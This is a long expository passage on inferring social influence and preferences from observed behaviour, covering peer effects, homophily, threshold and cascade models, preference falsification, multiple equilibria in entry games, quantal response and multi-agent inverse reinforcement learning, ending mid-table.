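Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, argues instead that the original estimates may have been wrong. Carrell and colleagues relied on one large effect, for one group of students, in a model with six peer effects. Angrist notes that a simpler version gave much smaller effects, significant only for the strongest students. Carrell and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. They found the effect in two separate sets of years and obtained similar, though imprecise, estimates for the randomly assigned half of the experiment. The dispute is hard to settle because both explanations predict that the designed squadrons would do worse than expected. However, misleading estimates alone don't explain why weak students did worse than under random assignment.

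Angrist objects more broadly that peer-effect regressions often give positive results for arithmetic reasons. If a regression predicts each student's behavior from a group average that includes the student, the coefficient is always one, as in the example of students grouped by birth month. Leaving the student out of the average avoids this, but the coefficient can still be positive because of conditions the students share. Suppose 11% of the variation in grades comes from conditions that two roommates share, and the rest is specific to each. Predicting one roommate's grades from the other's then gives a coefficient of 0.11, even if neither influences the other.

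Angrist finds this coefficient in the Dartmouth data. He therefore looks at test scores from before the roommates met, which sharing a room could not have affected. A student's own score strongly predicts college grades, but the roommate's score has an effect of −0.003 for every 100 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pairing roommates by test score would therefore probably not improve grades.

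Roommates may still influence each other through qualities that test scores don't measure. Fruehwirth (2014), in *Can achievement peer effect estimates inform policy?*, shows that the usual regressions mismeasure peer effects that arise from unobserved traits such as effort or motivation. Sacerdote did find that students earned better grades if their roommate had arrived expecting to graduate with honors. He also found a gain of 0.06 points from having a roommate in the top quarter of the admissions index, although this result was less statistically significant once he accounted for the student's own position in the index.

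Errors in the data can also create a false appearance of social influence. Angrist uses American census records to predict men's wages from their own schooling and the average schooling in their state. An additional year of a man's own schooling predicts wages about 7.6% higher, and an additional year in the state average predicts a further 2.9%. When he adds random errors to the individual schooling records, the estimated effect of own schooling falls to 5.2% and that of the state average rises to 4.6%. The errors largely cancel out in the state average, which therefore picks up some of the effect of each man's own schooling. Class averages of parents' education could mislead in the same way if students misreport how long their parents studied.

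Other biases work in the opposite direction. Random assignment makes roommates look slightly dissimilar because nobody can be their own roommate. If four students have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best student's possible roommates average 2 and the worst student's average 3. In *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects* (2016), Caeyers and Fafchamps derive formulas for this bias and a correction for it. The correction allows researchers to estimate endogenous and contextual effects together without instruments, but only by restricting correlated effects.

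In *On the Nature of Peer Effects in Academic Achievement*, Feld and Zölitz (2014) respond to Angrist by measuring the bias he describes with a placebo analysis, which applies the same method where no real effect is possible. They study students whose university randomly assigned them to class sections, and find that stronger classmates raise grades slightly on average but harm weak students. The result resembles the Air Force outcome, although nobody designed these groups.

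Angrist trusts studies more when they separate the people under study from the peers who might affect them. The Moving to Opportunity program, for example, offered randomly chosen families vouchers to move out of poor neighborhoods. Researchers tracked the families but not their new neighbors, and found little effect on employment or earnings, though mental health improved. He also approves of a French experiment by Crépon and colleagues, which offered job-search help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local labor markets. Job seekers did worse where more of the others received help, presumably because they were competing for the same jobs. Such experiments show what happens when the group changes, but they don't isolate the response to other people's behavior.

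### Friends who were already alike

In most data on friendship, friends were not assigned at random. Researchers often try to detect influence in such data by checking whether a person's behavior follows their friends' earlier behavior. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that this method generally fails because of *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to befriend each other.

In a hypothetical school, half the students are bookish and half are sporty, but nobody has recorded who is which. In any week, a bookish student has an 80% chance of going to the library and a sporty student has a 20% chance, whatever their friends do. Each student has one friend, always of the same type. Among students who stayed away last week, those whose friend went have a 50% chance of going this week, compared with 24% for those whose friend also stayed away. The first group is about twice as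 likely to go, even though friends have no influence, because students whose friend went are more likely to be bookish.

Comparing only students who behaved alike last week doesn't help, because one week's behavior is weak evidence of a student's type. A long record of each student's visits would be enough to infer it if types never changed, but real interests do change. Shalizi and Thomas's argument applies whenever an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. Friends then tend to have similar traits, so one friend's past behavior helps predict the other's future behavior. Researchers can distinguish influence from homophily only by measuring the relevant traits or making further assumptions about them.

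Christakis and Fowler reported in 2007 that obesity spreads between friends. As Angrist recounts, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher then found strong correlations between friends in acne, headaches and height. Friends don't affect each other's height, so correlations of this kind are poor evidence that obesity spreads.

Homophily can also undermine the use of friends' friends as instruments. Angrist describes a chain of friends who are similarly enthusiastic about basketball but do not influence each other. Their behavior still fits the equation for the chain, with a positive β. In his example γ equals −βη, so a friend's background predicts nothing, and the theorem of Bramoullé and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that βη + γ not be zero. But this requirement does not solve the problem if the trait that friends share is also related to their background. If bookish students tend to have educated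 parents, the education of Carla's parents suggests that Carla is bookish, and therefore that her friends Ben and Anna are too. It would then predict Anna's study time even if none of them influenced each other.

Researchers can separate social influence from prior similarity by randomizing something that happens to people's friends while leaving the friendships alone. If a school gives tutors to randomly chosen students and their friends then study more, prior similarity can't be the reason. However, the friends' response measures β only if the tutoring affects them through the tutored students' study time and not in other ways, such as by giving the tutored students better notes to share.

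### Missing links and limited attention

A researcher who uses a network also has to get the links right. Suppose Anna is influenced by Ben and Carla equally, but the survey records only Ben. Students respond to their friends' parents and not to their friends' study time, with β = 0 and γ = 0.5. An extra year of college for Carla's parents then adds half an hour to Ben's study time and a quarter of an hour to Anna's. The researcher, who believes that this quarter-hour must have come through Ben, divides it by the half-hour and concludes that β is 0.5. (A warning sign is that Ben's parents have only half as much effect on Anna as Carla's have on Ben.)

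Bramoullé and colleagues cite a proof that differences in group size generally identify the effects even when researchers don't observe every member of each group. Their 2019 survey reviews newer methods for networks that researchers know only imperfectly.

Even a complete list of Anna's friends doesn't show whom she listened to. On a social media platform, she may follow hundreds of people but see posts from only a few. Suppose she rates a proposal 4 out of 10 and her two friends rate it 1 and 9. She reads only the first friend's post and lowers her rating to 3. Because the friends' average is 5, a researcher who assumes that she responds to the average will conclude that she moves away from her friends' average rating.

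*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a model of changing opinions. On each occasion, a person notices one source, picked at random from those available, and has a fixed chance of responding to it. If they don't respond, their opinion changes only for unrelated reasons. The data don't record which source the person noticed or whether they responded, so the method estimates the probability of each possibility, re-estimates the strength of influence, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

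Someone who moves halfway toward a friend's opinion a quarter of the time has the same average response as someone who always moves an eighth of the way. But the first person's record shows no change on most occasions and a large change on the rest, which can distinguish the two. In simulated data, Thompson and colleagues found that leaving out selective attention made social influence look weaker than it was. In real data, including attention improved predictions of opinion changes not used to fit the model in 14 of 15 datasets. In more than half of them, it also changed the conclusion about whether people's responses are proportional to the size of the disagreement.

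Better predictions don't prove that people divide their attention in this way. The model assumes that every available source is equally likely to catch a person's attention and that everyone is equally responsive. Apart from social influence, it allows for only one common trend in opinions, so friends whose opinions change together for reasons of their own could still appear to be persuading each other.

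## Public behavior that differs from private preference

In the linear model of classmates' study time, a small change in one student's tastes has only a small effect on the class average. But when people choose whether to act, an equally small change can alter what everyone does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes such choices using each person's *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person does. For someone thinking of joining a riot, the threshold is the number of rioters at which the benefits of joining seem to outweigh the drawbacks, such as the risk of arrest, which falls as more people riot.

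### How one person can stop a riot

Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second.

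An observer who knows only the final number of rioters learns little about the crowd. If one person riots, the other 99 must have thresholds of at least 2, but they could all be waiting for one more rioter, or they could all be unwilling to join however many others did. If everyone riots, each of them might have been willing to riot alone. Watching people join one by one reveals more. Someone who holds back while 39 others riot and joins when there are 40 has a threshold of 40, provided that they could see everybody and reacted at once. For those who never join, the observer learns only that their thresholds exceed the final number.

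The jump does not depend on having exactly one person at each threshold. If F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at most r, a riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

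Chance can also make crowds from the same city behave differently. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in the city, and 100 random residents gather. In 37% of such crowds, no one has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14%, exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and no one has a threshold of 1, so only that person riots. About half of these crowds therefore produce at most one rioter. This means that a riot in one city but not in another is poor evidence that their residents differ.

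### Separate neighborhoods

Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from Thomas Schelling, who had applied it to people leaving a neighborhood. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed two kinds of residents at random on about two thirds of a board's 208 squares. Each resident wanted at least half of their neighbors on the eight surrounding squares to be of their own kind. Dissatisfied residents moved to the nearest empty square that satisfied them. At the start, about half of the average resident's neighbors were of the same kind. When everyone was satisfied, the average had risen to about four fifths in one group and five sixths in the other. The share of residents with no neighbors of the other kind had risen from about 10% to about 40%.

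No resident's preference required this much separation, and an alternating pattern would have satisfied everyone. But each move can leave former neighbors with too few neighbors from their own group, or new neighbors with too many from the other, and so cause further moves. The strength of the preference still matters, since the two groups separated only slightly when residents wanted only about a third of their neighbors to be like themselves.

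Schelling obtained a similar pattern when residents instead wanted three neighbors of their own kind and did not care whether the remaining squares were empty or held the other kind. About 75% of neighbors were again of the same kind, and 38% of residents had no neighbors of the other kind. An observer could not tell from the finished board whether residents minded being outnumbered or just wanted some neighbors of their own kind. Strong hostility between the two kinds could also have separated them.

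Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can produce sharp separation, but not that they did so in any real city. He deliberately left out organized discrimination and differences in income, and suggested that both might matter more than the process he studied. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, praises the model but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in the United States began.

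### Hiding a preference

We cannot infer from someone's threshold why they wait for others. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) mentions two possible reasons for joining a movement once others have: people may want to be associated with it, or they may take the turnout as a sign that it will succeed. A third possibility is that they supported it all along but were afraid to show it.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's *private preference* as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their *public preference* as the one they convey to others. *Preference falsification* means conveying a preference that differs from the private one. In Kuran's model, people gain more from siding with a party when it has more public supporters, but they lose more integrity the further their public position is from their private one. They ignore their own effect on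 who governs, because one person's influence is negligible.

In a simple version, let x be a person's private support for the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people they expect to support it publicly. Then

utility from backing the government = (1 − S) + (1 − x)

utility from backing the opposition = S + x.

Suppose a person publicly backs the opposition only if S + x is greater than 1, where S is the share of the population they expect to back it and x is how strongly they privately prefer it. Let x be 0.2 for everyone in one country and 0.8 for everyone in another. While nobody expects any opposition, everyone in both countries publicly backs the government, so their behavior doesn't reveal the difference in private preferences. If people come to expect that a quarter of the population will back the opposition, everyone in the first country still backs the government,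 but everyone in the second switches sides because 0.25 + 0.8 is greater than 1.

In Kuran's own example, opinions vary within a country. At first, no expectation about how many people will oppose the government could start a revolution. Private opinion then moves toward the opposition, initially with no public sign. But if people now came to expect that more than half of the population would oppose the government, 80% would end up doing so.

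People can also hide their support for the old government. If everyone in the first country expected everyone else to back the opposition, they would all back it too, even though they privately prefer the government. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters in Iran switched their support to Ayatollah Khomeini as the Shah's defeat became more likely. Crowds that cheer a revolution are therefore also weak evidence of what people privately want.

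Unpopular positions are more informative. If people expect 30% to back the opposition, anyone who does so must have an x above 0.7, whereas a government supporter's x could be anything up to 0.7. If they expect no opposition, backing the government reveals nothing about x. This inference assumes that everyone weighs reputation and integrity equally, but an open dissident may care less than others about reputation.

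Kuran's evidence is that some revolutions surprised nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study described the country as stable. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never* gives the same explanation for the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, arguing that people who concealed their dislike of communist governments misled even each other. But surprise alone doesn't prove that people were hiding their views, because Granovetter's two crowds would also surprise an observer even though nobody in them is lying.

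### Copying others to learn from them

People may also follow others because they think the others know something they don't. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) study people who decide one after another whether to adopt something new. An *information cascade* begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information.

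Suppose a new product is equally likely to be good or bad, and everyone would benefit equally from a good one. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier choices but not the clues behind them. The first person follows their clue. The second follows their own clue if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt the product, the third person will adopt it whatever their own clue suggests. An unfavorable clue would only cancel out the first person's favorable one, and the second person's choice would still be a reason to adopt. The fourth person learns nothing from the third person's choice, so they adopt the product too, as does everyone after them.

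In this example, about a quarter of cascades lead to the wrong choice. A majority vote based on 100 separate clues would almost never be wrong. Even if a million people adopt the product, their choices reflect only the clues of the first few.

Everyone in the cascade model has the same preferences, so the crowd's behavior hides people's private information, not their tastes. One way to distinguish a cascade from preference falsification would be to show people what others chose and then let them choose in secret. People who had been falsifying their preferences would change their behavior, while people in a cascade would choose as before because they sincerely think it is the better option. Because a cascade rests on so little information, reliable new facts can end it quickly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later models,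 also reports that cascades make mass behavior fragile.

### Eight charts for the same songs

To test whether a hit song would succeed again if history were rerun, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several separate markets for the same songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In two experiments with a total of 14,341 participants, visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

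Random assignment gave the worlds nearly the same mix of tastes, but their charts differed. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts reports that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among participants who chose independently, but came first in one world with social influence and 40th in another. A song in the independent top five had only a 50% chance of reaching the top five in such a world. Tastes still had some effect, since the songs that did best independently rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

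In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on the most popular songs than among independent participants. The concentration was greater in the second experiment, where the website listed songs by popularity instead of in random order. This order also meant that people saw the popular songs first, so the download counts alone may not explain the increase. Someone who saw only one world's chart could easily mistake this concentration for a shared taste in music. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

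Participants had little reason to worry about their reputations, because they could not share opinions with each other. They may have treated downloads as evidence of quality, as in a cascade, or just wanted to hear what others were hearing. The charts do not distinguish between these explanations.

### What Saudi men believed about other men

Reputation probably mattered more in an experiment in Riyadh. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 for sessions of about 30 people from the same area. The average participant knew half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, and the closest guess won a gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed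 too low.

The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that helps women find jobs. Of the men who had learned the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, although the difference between their response to the information and that of the remaining men was not statistically significant.

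Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three quarters of the men again. According to these men, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. In the informed group, 9% of the wives worked outside the home, compared with 7% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

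The researchers also worked with a company that was hiring about 300 women for a one-day survey job. The women could work from home or earn 20% more by interviewing people in malls. Some were told that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among those who weren't told this, 18% chose the malls. The information raised that share by 15 percentage points.

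Bursztyn and colleagues think the men had feared disapproval and overestimated how common it was. Learning of the others' support may instead have changed some men's own opinions, which the researchers did not ask about again. But the effect was about the same among men who had supported women's work from the start. In another survey, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' opinions only slightly, while men who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly.

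### What private answers add

Only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home, which could have suggested that most men were opposed if there had been no anonymous answers. But people may not trust a promise of anonymity, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked the national result with a *list experiment*. They gave some men a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported. Other men got the same list plus the statement about women's work. If the first group supported an average of 1.5 positions and the second 2.3, then 80% must support the added statement, provided that adding it doesn't change the other answers. The actual estimate was also 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. This method identifies the share of supporters in the group but usually not any particular man's opinion.

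Even an honest answer applies only to the question asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that surveyed students at King Saud University in Riyadh also underestimated support for women's employment, but that the pattern was markedly different for questions about its effects on the family. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to take a job, or she may not want one. This may partly explain why most of the informed men in Riyadh still chose the gift card.

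Secrecy can also make answers less considered, because a person who never has to defend an opinion may not have thought it through. The New Republic's review of Kuran's later book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, points out that exposing judgments to public scrutiny is sometimes valuable.

Secrecy also does not undo what people have already inferred from others. Someone who joined a cascade would give the same answer in a secret ballot, and someone who has seen the download counts may sincerely prefer the popular song. To find out what people would choose without this influence, researchers have to ask some people who have not seen what others chose, as Salganik and colleagues did with their independent group.

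## Strategic games with more than one equilibrium

In Kuran's model, people with the same private preferences can all back the government or all back the opposition, depending on what they expect of each other. Many other games also have several equilibria. Anyone inferring the players' payoffs from their behavior must then allow that the same payoffs could have led to a different outcome.

### Two firms and one market

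Suppose two airlines are deciding whether to fly between two small cities. Either would earn $3 million a year if it flew the route alone, but each would lose $1 million if both did. If only the first airline flies, it has no reason to stop and the second has no reason to start, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The reverse, with only the second airline flying, is also an equilibrium. An observer who sees only the first airline on the route might conclude that it expected higher profits than the second, although their prospects were identical.

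Economists call this an *entry game*. Around 1990, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss used such games to infer firms' profits from their decisions to enter markets, since researchers can seldom observe profits directly. They and Steven Berry avoided the ambiguity by counting the firms in each market. In the example, exactly one airline flies in either equilibrium, so the payoffs determine how many airlines fly but not which ones. But a route might have room for either one large airline or two small ones. To keep the number predictable, researchers had to assume that every firm has the same effect on its rivals.

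Molinari credits Elie Tamer with clarifying the nature of this problem in 2003. A model is *incoherent* if, for some payoffs, it makes no consistent prediction. It is *incomplete* if it allows several outcomes and doesn't specify which will occur, as in the entry game. Econometricians had often required models to predict a single outcome whatever the payoffs. In the entry game, this means assuming that at least one firm's entry has no effect on the other's profit, which rules out the interaction researchers wanted to measure.

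### Bounds on the cost of competition

An incomplete model can still rule out many payoffs. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (Kaido, Molinari and Stoye, 2019) analyzes a simple case with two firms and many markets. In each market, a firm's profit when alone is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other firm's. Competition reduces firm 1's profit by d1 and firm 2's by d2. Both firms know these profits and reductions, but the observer sees only which firms enter. Suppose both enter in 25% of markets and each enters alone in 37.5%.

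Every market has at least one firm, because either could make money alone. The outcome depends on which firms would still make money if they had to compete:

- Both would, with probability (1 − d1)(1 − d2), and both enter.
- Only firm 1 would, with probability (1 − d1)d2, and it enters alone.
- Only firm 2 would, with probability d1(1 − d2), and it enters alone.
- Neither would, with probability d1 × d2. Either firm may then enter alone, so we can call the market contested.

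Both firms enter only in the first case, so (1 − d1)(1 − d2) = 0.25. To solve for d1 and d2, we would need a second equation, which requires knowing which firm enters the contested markets.

Firm 1 enters alone at least whenever it is the only firm that could compete, so (1 − d1)d2 is at most 0.375. Adding the 25% of markets with both firms gives an upper bound of 0.625 on 1 − d1, so d1 is at least 0.375. By the same reasoning, 1 − d2 is at most 0.625. Since 1 − d1 equals 0.25/(1 − d2), it is at least 0.4, so d1 is at most 0.6.

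Any value of d1 from 0.375 to 0.6 fits the data, given a suitable *selection rule*, which specifies how often each equilibrium occurs when there are several. Three examples are:

| Who enters contested markets | d1 | d2 | Only firm 1 could compete | Only firm 2 could compete | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always firm 2 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Each firm half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
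| Always firm 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 15% | 37.5% | 22.5% |

In each row, each firm enters 37.5% of markets alone, and both enter the remaining 25%. A higher d1 requires a lower d2. For example, the two costs can't both be 0.6.

Firm 1 stays out of 60% of the markets that firm 2 serves. This share is a correct estimate of d1, the probability that competition would drive firm 1 out, only if firm 1 takes every contested market. Otherwise, firm 2 may have entered some of the markets it serves only because firm 1 wasn't there.

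A contested market also has a third equilibrium, in which each firm enters with some probability. If firms played it, some of these markets would have no entrants. No market in this example is empty, so the data rule out this equilibrium.

### Assuming the wrong selection rule

Suppose both costs are 0.5 and the firms split the contested markets equally, but a researcher assumes that firm 1, as the older company, always enters first. The researcher will estimate that d1 is 0.6 and d2 is 0.375, and conclude that competition hurts firm 1 much more. Firm 1 is alone in a market no more often than firm 2, and if it won every contested market, that could only be because competition hurt it more. The estimates fit the data perfectly, so the researcher cannot tell from the fit that the assumption is wrong.

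The mistake also leads to wrong predictions. If the government required firm 2 to serve every market, firm 1 would enter a share 1 − d1 of them, which is 50%, but the researcher would predict 40%. Someone who assumed no selection rule would predict between 40% and 62.5%. Molinari notes that the choice of rule can have considerable effects in practice, citing Berry's 1992 study of airlines, which compared a rule that the established airline moves first with a rule that the most profitable one does.

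According to *General Social Agents* (2025), game theory has no universally agreed criterion for choosing among equilibria that treat the players alike. Only 467 of the 1,487 games for which the paper derives a prediction have exactly one such equilibrium.

*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) derives a new rule for selecting an equilibrium in games where players gain only if they all choose the same option. With two players, the rule selects the option with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs. Suppose meeting at the library is worth 9 to Anna and 1 to Ben, and meeting at the pool is worth 4.5 to each. The square roots add up to 4 for the library and about 4.2 for the pool, so the rule selects the pool, although the library has the higher total payoff (10 rather than 9). An observer who saw Anna and Ben at the pool and assumed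 that people maximize the total payoff would wrongly infer that the pool has the higher total. The square-root formula does not generally hold for three players.

### Which airlines fly where

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, extended the bounds to larger games without assuming how one equilibrium is selected over another. They start with trial values for how each airline's profit depends on its costs, on demand and on each rival's presence. They then randomly draw the unobserved part of every airline's profit many times and find the equilibria for each draw. If the trial values are right, an outcome such as Delta and Southwest being the only airlines on a route must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is one of the equilibria. They reject the trial values if the observed frequency of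 any outcome falls outside these limits by more than sampling error can explain.

With two firms that don't randomize, these limits use all the information in the data. With more firms, they can allow some values that the data contradict, because they treat each outcome separately. Molinari describes methods that remove these values by also limiting how often groups of outcomes can occur.

Ciliberto and Tamer applied their method to 2,742 routes between American airports in the second quarter of 2001. When they assumed that all airlines had the same effect on their rivals, 83.7% of the routes had more than one set of airlines that could serve them in equilibrium. When they let the effects differ, the share rose to 95.1%. On 52.3% of routes, even the number of airlines could vary, so using only the number of airlines would not have avoided the problem.

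Airlines differed in how much they deterred rivals. In most versions of the model, small low-cost airlines deterred rivals more than American Airlines did. An airline also generally deterred rivals more if it served many other routes from the same airports. But the airlines that actually served a route matched one of the predicted equilibria on only about a third of routes. The estimates assume that the unobserved parts of profits follow normal distributions, and that each airline decides about one route while taking the rest of its network as given.

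Some predictions don't require a selection rule. The Wright Amendment was a law that limited flights from Dallas Love Field to a few nearby states. Ciliberto and Tamer predicted that repealing it would reduce the share of unserved routes from the airport by about 64%. They could give a single figure for each set of payoffs because competition only lowers profits in their estimated model, so a route is empty only if no airline could make money there alone. They could give only upper limits on the share of the new routes that each airline would fly, such as 47% for Southwest and 50% for Delta. *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, 2015) extends the model to include the prices airlines charge after they enter.

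### Narrowing the range

A variable that affects only one firm's profit can narrow the range of possible payoffs. Suppose the government picks some markets at random and offers firm 2 a subsidy of 0.2 to enter them. Both firms then enter a share (1 − d1)(1 − d2 + 0.2) of these markets, which is 0.2(1 − d1) more than elsewhere. If the share is 35% with the subsidy and 25% without it, then 1 − d1 is 0.5, so d1 and d2 are both 0.5. This calculation doesn't require a selection rule because contested markets never have both firms. The exclusion restriction is that the subsidy affects firm 1 only through firm 2's entry. It would fail if firm 2 used the money to cut prices, making competition more costly for firm 1.

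The calculation also requires knowing that profits are uniformly distributed. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that when the distribution has some unknown parameters, it is enough for each firm to have a variable that can raise or lower its profit without limit and doesn't affect the other's. When firm 2 is certain to stay out, for example, firm 1 faces an ordinary choice instead of a game, so we can infer from its decisions what it would earn alone. Real variables seldom vary that much, but they can still narrow the range.

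Ciliberto and Tamer measured an airline's cost of serving a route by the length of the detour through the airline's nearest hub. Berry had assumed that an airline's presence at an airport affects only its own profit. Ciliberto and Tamer dropped that assumption in a second version of their model because this presence may also draw customers away from rivals.

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that each firm's profit is private information. In the two-firm example, firm 1 would then know only the probability that firm 2 enters, p2. It would enter if its profit when alone were at least d1 × p2, so its own probability of entering would be p1 = 1 − d1 × p2. Similarly, p2 = 1 − d2 × p1. If d1 and d2 are below 1, these equations have only one solution and the game has one equilibrium. Each firm enters 62.5% of markets, which implies that both costs are 0.375/0.625, or 0.6.

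But this assumption conflicts with the rest of the data. If the firms decided independently, both would enter 39% of markets and neither would enter 14%, but the actual figures are 25% and zero. Private information also doesn't always remove the ambiguity, because other games of this kind have several equilibria.

Researchers can also restrict the selection rule without specifying it completely. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) shows how to include such restrictions when calculating which payoffs fit the data. In our example, assuming that the two equilibria with a single firm are equally likely implies that both costs are 0.5. Assuming instead that the selection is unrelated to the firms' unobserved profits would not narrow the range for d1, because all three rules in the table satisfy that assumption.

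### Noisy play can fit anything

In the models so far, players never make mistakes. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every action and chooses the action with the highest sum. Players' expectations about each other correctly allow for these errors. Under the most common assumption about the errors, each player follows a logit choice rule, with expected payoffs in place of utilities. This model often fits behavior in laboratory games much better than Nash equilibrium.

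Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that a good fit may be weak evidence for quantal response equilibrium. They prove that without the logit assumption, the model can fit any behavior in any single game, as long as every action occurs at least occasionally. This holds even if the errors for different actions must average zero and be independent of each other.

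For example, suppose the library is worth one unit more to Anna than the pool, given what Ben does, but she goes to the pool 90% of the time. Suppose also that the error for the library is always zero, while the error for the pool is +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. The pool's error averages zero, but 90% of the time it makes the pool look better than the library.

Requiring both errors to have the same distribution doesn't help if the errors can depend on each other. Suppose the library's error is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 10, and the pool's error is 2 higher, or 18 lower when adding 2 would exceed 10. Both errors then have the same distribution, but the pool again looks better 90% of the time.

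If we know only this much about the errors, we can't learn anything about payoffs from behavior in a single game, because we can find suitable errors for any payoffs. In the entry game, we could at least use the data to narrow d1 to a range, because we knew the distribution of the unobserved profits.

Haile and colleagues do not see their result as a criticism of quantal response equilibrium. Experimenters usually know the payoffs because they set them, and the logit formula can rule out a great deal of behavior in games with more than two actions. How much it rules out depends on the game, so Haile and colleagues recommend calculating the range of behavior the model could fit before treating a good fit as evidence.

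In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded to an earlier draft by restricting how players react to payoffs. They require players to choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and to choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while those of the other actions stay the same. Anna's visits to the pool would violate the first requirement.

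Comparing behavior across games can also make the model testable if the distribution of errors stays the same. Suppose we pay Anna a bonus worth two units for going to the library, and Ben's behavior doesn't change. The library is now worth three units more to her than the pool, so with either of the error distributions above, she would never go to the pool. More generally, no fixed distribution of errors could explain her going to the pool more often than before. But a failed test might only mean that the errors changed, because people may make different mistakes when more is at stake. Haile and colleagues cite experiments in which the errors needed to fit behavior varied with the size of the payoffs.

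*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests the quantal response model on laboratory games without assuming a formula for the errors. The games are variants of one in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. The players' pooled choices contradict the model, but more than half of the players, when tested individually, are consistent with it. This could be because players differ in ways that pooling obscures, or because there is too little data on each player to detect a violation.

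## Inferring the rewards of several interacting agents

The airlines in an entry game choose once, but many agents interact repeatedly, and what they do now changes the situation they face next. A *Markov game* describes these interactions. In each state, every player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices. The actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A player's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *joint policy* consists of one policy per player. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can increase their discounted total reward by changing only their own policy.

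*Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* searches for rewards that would make the agents' joint policy an equilibrium. The observer either knows this policy or estimates it from recorded actions. The *feasible reward set* contains every combination of reward functions, one per agent, that meets this condition. Even for a single agent, the set contains many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. With several agents, it can also contain combinations that define different kinds of games.

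### What one equilibrium reveals

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with a version of the stag hunt. Suppose Anna and Ben each hunt either stag or hare, and catch something only if they choose the same animal. A stag is worth 3 to each of them and a hare 1. An observer sees them both hunt stag every time.

For this to be an equilibrium, Anna must get at least as much from hunting stag as she would from hunting hare while Ben hunts stag. The same must hold for Ben. These two comparisons involve only four of the game's eight payoffs. The other four are payoffs for situations in which the player's partner hunts hare, and they can be anything. Two of the games that fit the observation are shown next to the true one, with Anna's payoff first:

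| | True game | Stag is always better | Disaster if both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Anna hunts stag, Ben hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
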